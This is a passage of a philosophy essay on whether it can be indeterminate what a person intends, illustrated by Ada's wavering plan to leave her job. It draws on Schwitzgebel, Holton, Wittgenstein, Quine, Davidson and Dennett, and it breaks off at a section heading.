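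Their more serious objection is that most beliefs have no stereotype. Socrates believed the cup contained hemlock, and drank from it. People who believe it is 6.30 in the morning may go back to sleep, or jump out of bed to catch a train. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly disposes most people to do anything, except perhaps to give the right answer in a quiz. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs, in combination with our other attitudes, help cause our dispositions, and that beliefs do not consist in those dispositions.

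This objection is weaker against a dispositional account of intention. Moore and Botterill stress that the content of an intention, unlike that of a belief, comes close to being an instruction to behave in a certain way. People who intend to leave a job tend to leave it when the time comes, whatever their reasons. Their preparations still depend on their other beliefs, since Ada would update her CV only if she thought employers would want to see it. If she has no date in mind, her friend may also wait a long time to see her show the central tendency, which is to leave.

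### Schwitzgebel's later answers

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel makes the stereotype more flexible. People who think plaid dungarees are hideous normally refuse to wear them, but might put them on to repel a suitor. He counts that unusual tendency as part of the belief. He could similarly say that Socrates did what someone in his position would do if he believed that the cup held hemlock. But this means nobody can list the whole stereotype. We extend it case by case by working out what a believer would do, and a critic will say that this already requires some grasp of the belief.

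He also answers the charge, which he attributes to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, that a theory of belief is unscientific if it leaves out the underlying mechanisms. He imagines an alien whose inner workings are as different from ours as possible, but who recoils from plaid dungarees, thinks less of anyone who wears them and would never buy a pair except as a joke. Most of us would say that the alien finds them hideous. Similarly, a discovery about how human brains produce extraversion would not show that only creatures with such brains can be extraverts. The alien example is convincing when a creature fully matches a stereotype. It is less useful for Ada, who matches only partly, because someone could accept that the alien has the belief and still think that a stored plan would settle a mixed human case.

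His argument about tacit belief bears on her more directly. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. It is implausible that she stores each of these beliefs separately, so representationalists distinguish a few stored core beliefs from the many tacit ones that a person can quickly derive from them. But people can also quickly derive things they did not already believe. Anyone who knows the rule about adding digits can soon work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, though few people believed it beforehand. Schwitzgebel adds that no evidence from cognitive science supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and he doubts that comparing how quickly people answer questions would reveal one.

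If Ada has a stored plan, it is similarly hard to say what the plan is. It might be to stop working for her employer, to get out of her present office or to be doing something better by Christmas. All three fit much of what she does, but a transfer to the sister company across the river would fulfil the second and not the first. One of them may be her plan, but wanting an answer about the transfer is no reason to assume so.

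In *Lack of Attitude*, Crane and Farkas (2026) disagree with both sides. They treat statements about what people believe as useful models of their unconscious dispositions, not as reports of robust, enduring states. If we extend that view to intention, "Ada intends to leave" could be a good model of her for the manager but a poor one for the recruiter.

### Degrees of belief and degrees of resolve

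Another reply is that in-between believers just have degrees of belief. Schwitzgebel had rejected this because Geraldine is quite confident in some situations that her son smokes and quite confident in others that he doesn't, rather than, say, 60% confident that he does.

In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) answers that someone's degree of belief can depend on background information, so it can be 0 in one situation and 1 in another. Mood might affect it too. An in-between state could then be a degree of belief that is very sensitive to context. He also describes a prankster who skates warily and shudders at the thought of the thin ice, but warns nobody because he would enjoy watching someone fall through. The prankster's tendencies are mixed, but he is sure that the ice is thin.

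The prankster poses little problem for Schwitzgebel, who counts malicious pleasure as an excuse and so agrees that the prankster believes the ice is thin. Rowbottom has a better point when he asks how anyone could measure the "proportion" of a stereotype that a person matches, since the list of tendencies may be infinite. Schwitzgebel talks of proportions only "roughly speaking" and lets whoever describes the person judge.

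Suppose we score the strength of Ada's resolve in the same way, at 0.9 on Sunday evening and 0.1 on Tuesday morning. These scores might predict what she would do if an offer arrived on either day. But they don't help us decide whether she has the intention on Wednesday, when she is working on a spreadsheet and not thinking about the matter. Context-sensitive degrees describe an in-between state well, and Rowbottom has no fundamental objection to such states. Degrees also need not count against stored representations. *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?* (Rowbottom, 2021) argues that a theory like Fodor's can allow for them.

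### Two plans for one end

Some mixed behaviour comes from a definite but complicated intention. In Bratman's video game, a player shoots at two targets, knowing it is impossible to hit both. Richard Holton gives a more everyday case, which Archer examines at length in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*. Your library books are badly overdue, and you will lose your borrowing privileges unless you return or renew them today. You could drop them off after the departmental seminar, but you will probably be distracted by ideas and cycle straight home. You could renew them online, but your password is on a piece of paper at home, and you would need your laptop. So you go to the seminar with the books and the laptop in your bag.

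Archer thinks that a good description of this case must not imply that you are irrational for having both plans, but must explain why it would be irrational to leave either the books or the laptop behind while you have both plans. If you intend to return the books and also intend to renew them, you intend two things that you know can't both happen. If you have the single intention to return *or* renew them, you don't need to pack the books, since renewing them would be enough.

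Perhaps, then, you intend to return the books and, if you fail, to renew them. Archer objects that "if I don't return them, I will renew them" is logically equivalent to "I will return or renew them", which your intention to return them already covers. That seems wrong, because intending to return the books doesn't get them back to the library, and someone who expects to cycle straight home has an excellent reason to carry the laptop. The conditional description is therefore better than Archer allows.

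Holton thinks you have two *partial* intentions. He calls an intention partial if the person also has an alternative intention designed to achieve the same end. He thinks partial intentions need not be consistent with one another, just as someone can be 45% confident of one thing and 55% confident of its opposite. Archer objects that this definition describes the puzzling situation without explaining it. He thinks you intend to keep your library privileges and intend to *try* to do so in each of two ways. Trying to return the books is compatible with trying to renew them. Bratman says something similar about the video game.

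Holton had anticipated this answer. He says that the library is not under siege, so it is odd to say that you intend to "try" to return the books. He adds that if you get home and find them still in your bag, you never tried. Archer replies that a bad memory can be as much of an obstacle as a siege, and that people can intend to try and then forget. Both replies seem right.

He still has to show that an intention to try would require you to pack the books. He uses a demanding notion of trying, on which people try to do something only if they do everything in their power that they believe is necessary for it. If Emma has $500 at an auction and stops bidding for a vase at $350, he says, she has stopped trying to buy it. Bratman's player meets this condition for both targets, as long as the player doesn't think that winning one game requires abandoning the other.

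Luca Ferrero also holds that ordinary intentions with complex contents are enough for such cases. An example would be an intention to keep two options open until more information arrives.

None of these descriptions makes it indeterminate what you are doing with the books. Even a partial intention in Holton's sense is wholly present, and he calls it partial because you also have a competing intention. Ada may be in the same position. If she is set on having a good salary next year, she might update her CV to keep one route open and renew her permit to keep the other open. She would then have a determinate intention to leave if a better job turns up and to stay otherwise.

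With enough conditions, we could fit a complicated intention to almost any behaviour, so Schwitzgebel's limit on excuses is a useful guide here. We should attribute the conditional plan to Ada if it helps to predict what she will do next, or if she would recognise it as hers, but not merely because it fits what she did last month.

### Plans that are still open

A person can also act on an intention before knowing what would fulfil it. The paper *Inquiry in Action* defends this possibility, arguing that people sometimes act in response to a problem they cannot yet describe properly, and discover at least some of what the action requires as they act.

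Suppose that Ada sat down with her CV one Saturday morning to "sort out work", without knowing whether that would mean a new employer, shorter hours or a different manager. While writing, she noticed that she had nothing to say about the last two years, and realised that the kind of work she was getting bothered her much more than the firm did. She certainly intended something that morning, and updating the CV was part of doing it. But there may be no answer to whether a change of manager would have fulfilled the intention she had before she started writing.

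Such a case differs from one in which it is unclear whether Juliet has an intention at all. Moore and Botterill draw a related distinction for belief. If you notice a few drops of water falling and don't know whether that counts as rain, it is unclear whether you believe it is raining. This is because the content of the belief has borderline cases, not because your tendencies are mixed like Juliet's.

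### Telling the cases apart

Suppose Ada's friend has checked for missing facts, such as a signed contract with a competitor, and for ordinary excuses, but Ada's behaviour still looks mixed.

Ada may intend to leave but be only weakly committed to it. The friend can check this by looking at what it takes to stop her. If she is weakly committed, she does what people who intend to leave do, on Tuesdays as well as Sundays, but gives up when she meets a small obstacle or her firm offers her a small rise.

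To tell whether Ada has two conflicting plans or one complicated plan, the friend could mention the CV and the permit to her in the same conversation. If she has one conditional plan, she will see no conflict and can state the condition, perhaps that she will go if someone offers her a four-day week. If she has two conflicting plans, she will probably feel that she has to give one up. Moore and Botterill note that rational people feel this pressure about their beliefs once an inconsistency becomes obvious.

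If the content of Ada's intention is the only thing unsettled, she will pursue it steadily but hesitate over particular outcomes. She will have drafted her resignation letter and worked out the rent, and will hesitate only when someone mentions the sister company.

Ada's intention may be borderline if her tendencies stay mixed in ordinary circumstances, she cannot name a condition that explains the mix, and she hesitates about leaving itself. Even then, she might have a definite plan that she loses sight of during the week. To check, her friend might remind her on Tuesday of what she said on Sunday. If Ada says "oh yes" and carries on from where she left off, she probably intended to leave all along. If she starts to wonder whether she should leave, she probably had not decided to leave and did not intend to. But she might do a little of each, looking up her notice period as though the matter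 were settled and then asking her friend whether going is a good idea. If she keeps responding like that, and the friend has found no other explanation, there is a good case for calling her intention borderline.

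## Wittgenstein on uncertainty about other minds

Suppose Ada's friend has made all of these checks and still can't say whether Ada intends to leave. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that people who are uncertain about someone else often haven't missed anything. In notes from the last years of his life, published after his death, he argued that some of this uncertainty comes from the concepts we use to describe people, and that more evidence would not remove it. The relevant notes are mostly about pain, irritation and grief, so whether they apply to Ada is a further question.

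### What "constitutional" means

In the second volume of *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology* (§657), Wittgenstein imagines someone objecting that we can't recognise pain with certainty "just from externals", such as groans and grimaces. He replies that there is no other way to recognise it, and that "the uncertainty is constitutional. It is not a shortcoming." He adds that the uncertainty lies in our concepts, "our instrument". We can replace a thermometer that sticks with a better one, but Wittgenstein's point is that we have no better way of detecting pain than by signs such as groans and grimaces.

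Sorgiovanni (2020), in *Wittgenstein on the Constitutive Uncertainty of the Mental*, points to other remarks which show that Wittgenstein thought we can sometimes be sure what someone else feels. In Sorgiovanni's example, someone strikes their thumb with a hammer, grimaces and clutches it. An onlooker who took this for pretence would seem inattentive, deluded or ignorant of what the word "pain" means. Wittgenstein's own example is a border dispute. Two countries can disagree about where their border runs without every inhabitant's nationality being in doubt.

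Behaviour also couldn't all be pretence. Vaaja explains in *Wittgenstein's "Inner and Outer"* that Wittgenstein regarded pretending as a complicated skill that people have to learn. A newborn baby can't pretend to be in pain, and nobody could understand what pretending is without taking some behaviour as genuine.

### The rules of evidence

In *Zettel*, another posthumous collection, Wittgenstein writes that the uncertainty concerns "the rules of evidence" rather than the particular case (§555). Sorgiovanni gives examples of such rules. Rubbing one's cheek while groaning is evidence of toothache. Having told the truth about an intention in the past is evidence that one is telling the truth about it now.

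These rules do not always give an answer. They sometimes conflict, as when a man's cries suggest severe pain but something in his manner suggests that he is exaggerating. In other cases, the circumstances are so unusual that it is unclear whether a rule applies at all. A groan is normally evidence of pain, but if a patient groans under anaesthetic, we may not know whether that counts as evidence.

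Sorgiovanni expects Wittgenstein to reply that we can't complete the rules by adding exceptions, because we can always imagine another case in which none of the listed exceptions applies and the rule still gives the wrong answer. For example, we might say that a rushed apology is usually insincere, except when the speaker is late for a train, is nervous, or always talks fast, and there would still be other cases we hadn't listed. This seems right, but it shows only that no finite list of exceptions is enough. Wittgenstein makes the stronger claim that the looseness is a basic feature of mental concepts and doesn't come from the complexity of what goes on inside people.

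A thought experiment in *Zettel* (§557) helps to show why he believed this. He imagines people who can observe one another's nervous systems and use what they see to tell real feelings from feigned ones. We can easily imagine them acting on these observations without doubt, but we can also imagine people who react to ordinary outward behaviour with the same confidence. So certainty depends on what people accept as settling the matter, not only on how far inside a person the evidence comes from.

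Vaaja quotes Wittgenstein's remark that a court could have a long dispute about whether someone was irritated, but not about the result of a sum. People agree about what settles a calculation, and anyone who keeps rejecting a correct proof has made a mistake. But two people with the same evidence can disagree about whether a man was irritated without either being irrational.

### The experienced judge

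Some people are nevertheless better than others at telling what people feel. Wittgenstein says their predictions are generally more accurate, and that they learn through experience and the occasional tip from someone else, not by taking a course. He allows that there are rules for judging people, but thinks that they are not systematic and that it takes experience to use them well.

Such people often rely on what he calls *imponderable* evidence, meaning evidence that nobody can weigh or set out for others to check. It includes "subtleties of glance, of gesture, of tone". Someone might recognise a genuine look of love but be unable to describe how it differs from a pretended one. Sorgiovanni compares this to an art critic who can tell at a glance who painted a picture. The critic may have started with rules of thumb about brushwork and colour, but after examining hundreds of paintings can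 also tell when those rules are misleading.

Imponderable evidence is still evidence. Suppose a colleague who has watched dozens of people leave the firm hears Ada discuss next year's project and becomes sure that Ada is leaving. The colleague can't say what gave it away, but it was presumably something in Ada's voice or choice of words. Suppose a friend heard the same conversation and noticed nothing. In one sense they had the same evidence, since both heard the same sounds, but in another sense the colleague had more, because she picked up something the friend missed.

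### Patterns in the weave of life

Wittgenstein also addresses what mental states are, describing grief as a pattern that recurs, with variations, "in the weave of our life". If someone's expressions of sorrow and joy alternated with the ticking of a clock, we would have neither the pattern of sorrow nor the pattern of joy, even if each expression looked perfect on its own. The pattern also depends on what comes before and after each expression.

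In *Zettel* (§567), Wittgenstein says that we judge an action against the whole swarm of human actions around it. He then compares life to a carpet in which a pattern, such as pretence, is not always complete and often varies (§568). In another note, he describes someone who smiles but later reacts in ways that fit neither real nor simulated joy. He suggests that we might say of such a person, "I don't know my way around with him."

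One objection is that a pattern may help us recognise grief without being what grief is. A doctor recognises measles by the pattern of spots, but measles is an infection. Sorgiovanni considers an objection of this kind and answers that it assumes grief is what it is purely because of its intrinsic qualities, an assumption Wittgenstein rejects. This explains Wittgenstein's position but does little to defend it. The ticking clock example is a better defence, because it is hard to believe that a man grieved at every tick and rejoiced at every tock, however intense his feelings were at each moment.

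If grief is a pattern, it can be partly present, and there need not be any further fact that settles whether the man is grieving. Ada's resolve also alternates, but over a week rather than a second. This gives her time to do some planning on a Sunday, but not to get much done.

### The argument in steps

We can now put together an argument that some questions about other minds have no answer:

1. Our mental concepts have outward criteria: what people do and say, and in what circumstances, is part of what we go by in learning and applying them.
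2. These criteria do not form a complete system, so in some cases they support neither answer, even given all the possible evidence.
3. No hidden inner item decides the cases that the criteria leave open.
4. Nothing else decides them either.
5. So in some cases there is no fact about whether a person is in a given mental state.

Wittgenstein never set out the argument like this, and the fourth premise is an addition it needs. Epistemicists would reject that premise, since they think the way people use a word fixes a boundary even where nobody can find it.

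The first premise comes from Wittgenstein's remark that an "inner process" needs outward criteria. As Sorgiovanni puts it, part of having a sensation is being disposed, under normal conditions, to express it in certain ways. Wittgenstein opposed the idea that a sensation merely causes behaviour, as the works of a clock move its hands. The premise allows for people who hide their pain. But we can also accept it and still think that a particular person, at a particular time, has a definite pain that nobody could detect.

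So the argument depends heavily on the third premise. In his *Last Writings*, Wittgenstein says it is misleading to think of real irritation as the expression on "an inner face", perfectly clear in itself, which the outer face shows only imperfectly. Sorgiovanni takes him to mean that sometimes there is no fact about whether a person is irritated. That is a natural reading, but we can't tell which cases are unclear from a warning against assuming that the inner face is always clear.

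The premise is more plausible for some mental states than for others. People sometimes wonder whether they are really sorry, or really in love, and go over what they have said and done to find out. They would hardly need to if a clear inner item settled the question. Pain is different because, as Vaaja stresses, Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to doubt whether one is in pain oneself. If the man who may be hamming it up can say without any possibility of doubt whether it hurts, it is hard to believe there is no fact about it. So pain, the example in §657, is one of the worst examples for the argument as a whole, and irritation, remorse and love are better ones.

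### Can the judge know what the rules leave open?

Sorgiovanni warns against moving too quickly from the second premise to the conclusion. He distinguishes *epistemic* indeterminacy, where the rules of evidence leave open whether someone is in a mental state, from *metaphysical* indeterminacy, where there is no fact about it. He thinks Wittgenstein accepted both but did not think the first always implies the second.

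Sorgiovanni thinks that an experienced judge can sometimes just see that a man is irritated, even when the rules don't decide whether he is. Since nobody can know what isn't so, there must be a fact in those cases. Sorgiovanni therefore rejects the first step of a tempting argument that there is no fact when the rules don't decide. That step is the claim that nobody can know in such cases whether the man is irritated. The argument continues that any fact would then be hidden from us in principle, and that Wittgenstein rejected the idea that the mind is hidden in that way.

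Sorgiovanni's textual evidence is a set of remarks at the end of what used to be Part II of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein describes being "sure, sure" that someone is not pretending while a third person is not convinced. He then mentions what we say when somebody doubts "what we recognise to be clearly genuine", although "we cannot prove anything". The passage about experienced judges, which comes next, does use the word "knowledge". But in the remark about recognising, Wittgenstein is reporting what people say in such a disagreement, and people also say such things when they are wrong. So the remarks fit Sorgiovanni's reading but don't quite establish it.

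Sorgiovanni's examples also have a problem. To show that someone could know whether the man is hamming it up, he suggests imagining a person who knows the man well, or who has experience of telling overplayed expressions from real ones. But someone who knows the man well has more evidence, from years of watching him. By Sorgiovanni's own definition, the rules were supposed to leave the question open even given *all* the possible evidence. If an old friend can settle it by drawing on those years, it seems the question was open only to people with less evidence.

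Sorgiovanni could reply that the evidence favours one answer, even though no rule leads from it to a verdict that everyone must accept. Two people might have the same history with the man and the same view of his face, and one of them might respond correctly to what they both see while the other does not. This reply is coherent, and it is probably the best version of his view.

But we still need some reason to think that this judge knows and isn't merely confident. Wittgenstein mentions better predictions. If she says that the man is exaggerating, and he is seen dancing ten minutes later, that supports her. But the dancing is itself evidence, and was among the possible evidence all along. Suppose instead that nothing the man ever does or says would favour her answer over its opposite. Her record in other cases could still count for something, as an art critic's record with documented paintings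 counts when the critic judges an undocumented one. But the critic's record counts because somebody definitely painted the picture. To rely on the judge's record in the same way, we have to assume that the man is definitely exaggerating or definitely not.

Sorgiovanni comes close to granting this. He compares seeing an expression as genuine with *aspect perception*, which Wittgenstein discusses in the same pages. In aspect perception, something looks different although we can see that it hasn't changed, as when we see a drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. It makes no sense to say that we *know* the drawing is a duck, because it isn't definitely either. But someone who suddenly recognises an acquaintance in a crowd does come to know who it is. Sorgiovanni says that behaviour is like the acquaintance, "assuming that it is not metaphysically indeterminate" whether the person is in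 pain. With that assumption, the comparison explains how a judge could know, but it doesn't show whether a given case is like the acquaintance or the duck-rabbit.

His main distinction still holds despite all this. A gap in the rules does not by itself show that there is no fact. When Ada's friend can't find a rule that settles the question, it is worth asking the colleague with the good ear before concluding that there is no answer.

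### Where the uncertainty comes from

Wittgenstein's interpreters mostly agree that he did not think we are uncertain about other minds because they are hidden. They disagree about how he explained the uncertainty instead, and about whether he kept the idea.

Peter Hacker emphasises our instinctive reactions to one another. Some people are trusting and others suspicious, even before they learn any words for feelings. On his reading, the rules of evidence are loose because they reflect these differences. Michel ter Hark, in *Wittgenstein's Metaphysics of the Inner and the Outer*, emphasises the situations in which we talk about other minds. Our psychological concepts are based on these situations, which are themselves indefinite.

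The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for a case in *Zettel* (§566), where Wittgenstein asks whether there could be people who always trust one another, so that doubt about expressions of feeling is quite foreign to them. If differences in trust were the whole explanation, these people would have no constitutional uncertainty. If the situations are indefinite, some would remain, since a trusting person can still be puzzled by a smile that fits neither joy nor pretence. Ada's case is similar. Her friend doesn't suspect her of lying about how she feels on Sundays, so ter Hark's explanation fits her case better than Hacker's.

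In *Wittgenstein on Psychological Certainty*, Danièle Moyal-Sharrock argues that Wittgenstein finally gave up the claim that statements about other minds are inherently uncertain. She thinks he came to see that some of them are logically beyond doubt, so that we can be as certain that someone else is in pain as we are that we are in pain ourselves. The only exceptions she suggests are pathological, such as dyssemia, a rare disorder that affects people's ability to express or recognise basic physical signs of feeling.

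Sorgiovanni isn't convinced that Wittgenstein came to think this, but his main reply is that it wouldn't matter if he had. Constitutional uncertainty belongs to the rules of evidence rather than to each case, so it can be beyond doubt that one person is in pain while the rules leave open whether another is. This seems correct, and the border dispute illustrates it. Moyal-Sharrock has a good argument against the view that all our judgements about other minds are shaky, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that the rules leave some cases open, which is the claim that matters for Ada.

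### Whether he loved her

The philosopher Lars Hertzberg describes a widow who looks back on her marriage and asks herself whether her husband really loved her. She remembers his tenderness, his patience and his joy in her company, but also their quarrels, his sarcasm and the times when he seemed to forget that she existed. Perhaps he was shy, or worn down by work. Perhaps the tenderness was habit, or a way of keeping her from leaving. Hertzberg says that she "does not know what to make of what she has", and is not looking for more evidence.

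Kronqvist (2026), in *Did He Love?*, explains why more evidence wouldn't help. If the widow found "I love her" in her husband's diary, she could still ask what he meant by it and whether he was being honest with himself. A psychologist could list ten criteria of love and count any husband who met six of them as loving, but that wouldn't answer her question. What each memory shows depends on the story she fits it into. A tired look might mean that work had exhausted him or that he had grown tired of her. Another widow with the same memories might be certain that he loved her, or certain that he didn't.

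Love is a better example than pain, because love clearly shows itself over time. "Love is not a feeling", Wittgenstein wrote, and he added that we put love to the test but not pain. We might say that love can't have been real because it went away so quickly, but nobody says this about pain.

Hertzberg thinks it would be good for the widow to see that her question has no unique answer. Kronqvist is more cautious about what her distress shows. Constitutional uncertainty is part of the concept of love in every marriage, even those in which nobody has doubts, so it can't fully explain why this widow doubts. Kronqvist suggests that the trouble may lie in how the widow is able to respond to her dead husband and their life together. Perhaps she never felt loved by anyone, or only now sees in her daughter's marriage a kind of openness that she missed in her own. She may even be asking about his love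 because she is uneasy about her own love for him.

That caution is also useful for Ada's friend, who may be unable to decide whether Ada intends to leave partly because the friend would hate to see her go. But it leaves open whether the husband loved his wife. Kronqvist says that the widow's feelings alone can't determine this, and that an answer has to take some account of how he saw the marriage. He might have thought about it a good deal and been devoted to her in his reserved way, or his feelings might have been as mixed as her memories of him.

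### From feeling to intention

Another of Sorgiovanni's examples, a habitual liar who declares a plan, can help show whether any of this applies to intention. Suppose Tom has lied about his plans for years and now announces that he is moving to Lisbon in the spring. People who announce a plan usually have it, but Tom usually doesn't. Sorgiovanni thinks the rules of evidence could fail to settle whether Tom is sincere, even given all the possible evidence, and that someone who knows him well might still see that he is.

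All the possible evidence would probably settle whether Tom intends to go. He might be learning Portuguese in private, for example, or have given notice on his flat. And if he must be either sincere or lying, there is already a fact about what he intends. If he is lying, he knows that he has no plan to go, and his listeners are uncertain because he is good at deceiving them. Their uncertainty is then ordinary rather than constitutional.

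Suppose instead that Tom has announced so many plans that he no longer keeps track of which ones he means. If a friend booked the flights, he would pack and go. If everyone laughed, he would laugh too and say that he had been joking, and he would believe it. His announcement then fits the pattern of neither a sincere declaration nor a lie, much like the smile that fits neither real nor simulated joy. In this case, plausibly nothing settles whether he intended to move when he said he would.

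Wittgenstein's account suits intention better than pain in some ways. A pain can last for only a second, but intending to leave a job normally involves planning, resisting distractions and acting when the time comes, which take weeks or months. The account suits intention less well when someone decides suddenly. Ada's forgotten decision on the train took only a moment, and she still intended to resign, whereas grief doesn't seem to work like that. So the account applies best to intentions that build up gradually, without a clear moment of decision.

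We must also distinguish indeterminacy from not having made up one's mind. Wittgenstein remarks in *Zettel* (§582) that if someone meets me in the street and asks where I am going, and I answer "I don't know", he assumes that I have no definite intention, not that I have one but don't know whether I can carry it out. If Ada gives that answer when her friend asks about her plans, the friend should usually conclude that she doesn't intend to leave.

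An experienced judge is also less helpful with intention than with feeling. Wittgenstein's test for good judges is whether their predictions come true. Suppose a colleague who is a good judge of people says in October that Ada is going to leave her job, and by Christmas she has left. The prediction was right, but Ada may have decided only in December, when a better offer arrived. In that case, her leaving doesn't show that she intended to leave in October.

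## Interpretation in Quine, Davidson and Dennett

Suppose Ada's brother thinks she intends to leave her job, her flatmate thinks she intends to stay, and each can explain everything she has done so far. Waiting to see what she does next might not settle the question. The American philosophers W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett imagined interpreters with all the evidence that behaviour could ever provide. Each concluded that more than one interpretation might still fit, though they disagreed about how much this matters.

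### Quine's translator

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's thought experiment about a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, because that is what she would have said. If she has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no, she can test this guess by asking "Gavagai?" as she points to different things. He says "Evet" when she points to another rabbit and "York" when she points to an owl. After enough trials, she can conclude that whatever prompts him to accept "Gavagai" would prompt her to accept "Lo, a rabbit".

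A second translator hears the same answers and writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so every trial that supports the first translation supports this one equally. We might try to decide between the translations by pointing to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal. But the second translator can reply that the expression we took for "is the same as" means "is part of the same rabbit as", and an odd translation of one word can always be defended in this way, by changing how we translate other words.

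So far this shows only that the evidence underdetermines the translation. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that evidence underdetermines theories in physics too, and nobody concludes from this that there are no physical facts. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because both translations would still fit even if we settled on one theory of nature and so fixed all the physical facts, including how the speaker would respond to any question. He thought that if the physical facts don't settle a question, nothing does, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

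This last step depends on which physical facts are relevant. Quine counted only the speaker's dispositions to accept or reject sentences. Robert Kirk objected that if those really are all the facts about translation, indeterminacy follows at once, and the comparison with physics does no work. If there are others, perhaps in the speaker's brain or his history, Quine hasn't shown that they leave both translations standing. (John Searle and others complained that Quine's conclusion would also leave speakers without a definite meaning for their own words.)

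Quine didn't think any of this made translation impossible. In practice the translator writes "rabbit", because it makes conversation easier. Translators who preferred different translations would still make the same predictions about what the speaker will do next.

### Davidson's thermometer

Davidson gave the interpreter the larger job of working out what the speaker believes as well as what the words mean. If a man says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby, the interpreter can see that he holds the sentence true. But he holds it true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather, so the interpreter has one piece of evidence and two unknowns. Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter treats the speaker as a rational person whose beliefs and other attitudes make sense in the circumstances. The interpreter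 can then reasonably assume that the man believes it is raining, so "Es regnet" probably means that it is raining.

The same difficulty arises with actions, which Davidson explained by pairing a desire with a belief. Someone adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it. But a cook who wanted to ruin the stew, and believed that sage would ruin it, would add it too. Similarly, Ada may have renewed her parking permit because she wants to stay, or because she wants to leave and believes that leaving will take her until the autumn. We could ask her, but to use her answer we have to know what she means, which again depends partly on what she believes. So the interpreter has to work out meanings, beliefs and desires together, and judge them by how well they make sense of the person as a whole.

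Davidson thought that some choice remains even then. An interpreter can take "Rome" to refer to Rome, or to the area 100 miles south of Rome, provided that he also takes "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is true either way. Similarly, if a woman calls emeralds "blue", we can say that she means green and is right, or that she means blue and is wrong. Davidson held that no fact about the world settles which interpretation is correct, and that the choice doesn't matter as long as the interpreter sticks to one scheme.

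Unlike Quine, Davidson didn't think that indeterminacy abolished the facts about meaning. He compared the choice between interpretations to a choice of temperature scale. Air at 0° Celsius is also at 32° Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal. In a passage that Engel (1995) quotes in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, Davidson says that whatever stays the same across the different scales is the fact of the matter.

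Some disagreements about Ada are harmless in this way. Her brother might say that she intends to go as soon as the right job comes along and to stay until then. Her flatmate might say that she intends to stay until the right job comes along and then go, but the two would make all the same bets about what she will do.

Davidson's comparison also shows that a disagreement is harmless when one description can be converted into the other. Multiplying a Celsius reading by 1.8 and adding 32 gives the Fahrenheit reading, so if one thermometer reads higher today than yesterday, the other does too. But if the brother expects Ada to accept a job offer and the flatmate expects her to refuse it, no rule converts one forecast into the other. Dennett thought Davidson had overlooked disagreements like this.

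### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can rely on a thing's design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Or we can adopt the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do what would get it those things if its beliefs were true. (Researchers have since built formal versions of this method for inferring goals from recorded actions.)

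Dennett shows how powerful the method is by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. A Martian and an Earthling listen as Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. Unless the Martian also thinks in terms of beliefs and desires, the Earthling's success will seem inexplicable to it.

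On Dennett's view, to have beliefs is simply to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. A lectern doesn't qualify, because we can predict that it will stay put without supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there.

We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter. It never works perfectly, because people forget things, get tired and deceive themselves. Dennett compares some of these cases to a partly melted amplifier, which no longer has a correct wiring diagram. When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, the stance may give no stable answer, and he concludes that there is then no fact about exactly what the person believes. Two sets of attributions may also predict the person about equally well, and better than any others.

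### Bars in the noise

To explain how two interpretations could both describe something real, *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with six printed frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which gives five black bars. It then added random noise. Frame D is almost clean. Frames A and C each have 25% noise, with different dots affected, but the bars are still easy to see. Frame F has so much noise that nobody could find the bars.

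Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a dot-by-dot list. That list takes 900 bits for each frame, one per dot. For frame D, we can describe the bars and then list the few exceptions, which takes far fewer bits. Frames A and C have many more exceptions. If 25% noise means that each dot has a one in four chance of being the wrong colour, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits on average, which still saves something. If each dot were as likely to be wrong as right, the exceptions alone would take 900 bits, and mentioning the bars would be pointless.

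Often we don't need an exact copy. If we only want to transmit "bars with 25% noise", frames A and C show the same pattern, although they differ dot by dot.

Two observers, Jones and Brown, bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong less often, perhaps 5% of the time, but he works much harder for each prediction. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones replies that his own pattern can't be an illusion, because he would have gone broke betting on it.

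He has a point. Suppose Jones is wrong 30% of the time and both men bet £1 at even odds. Jones makes an average of 40p a bet and Brown makes 90p. Jones will still end up richer if his simpler method lets him place three bets while Brown places one.

But Jones and Brown don't contradict each other. Brown's pattern contains Jones's bars and adds some detail, which Jones could accept and still think not worth including. The example shows that a pattern can be real even though someone else has a more accurate one. To show that two conflicting patterns can both be real, Dennett has Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella, whose beliefs and desires they describe in similar but not identical ways.

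### Two interpretations of Ada

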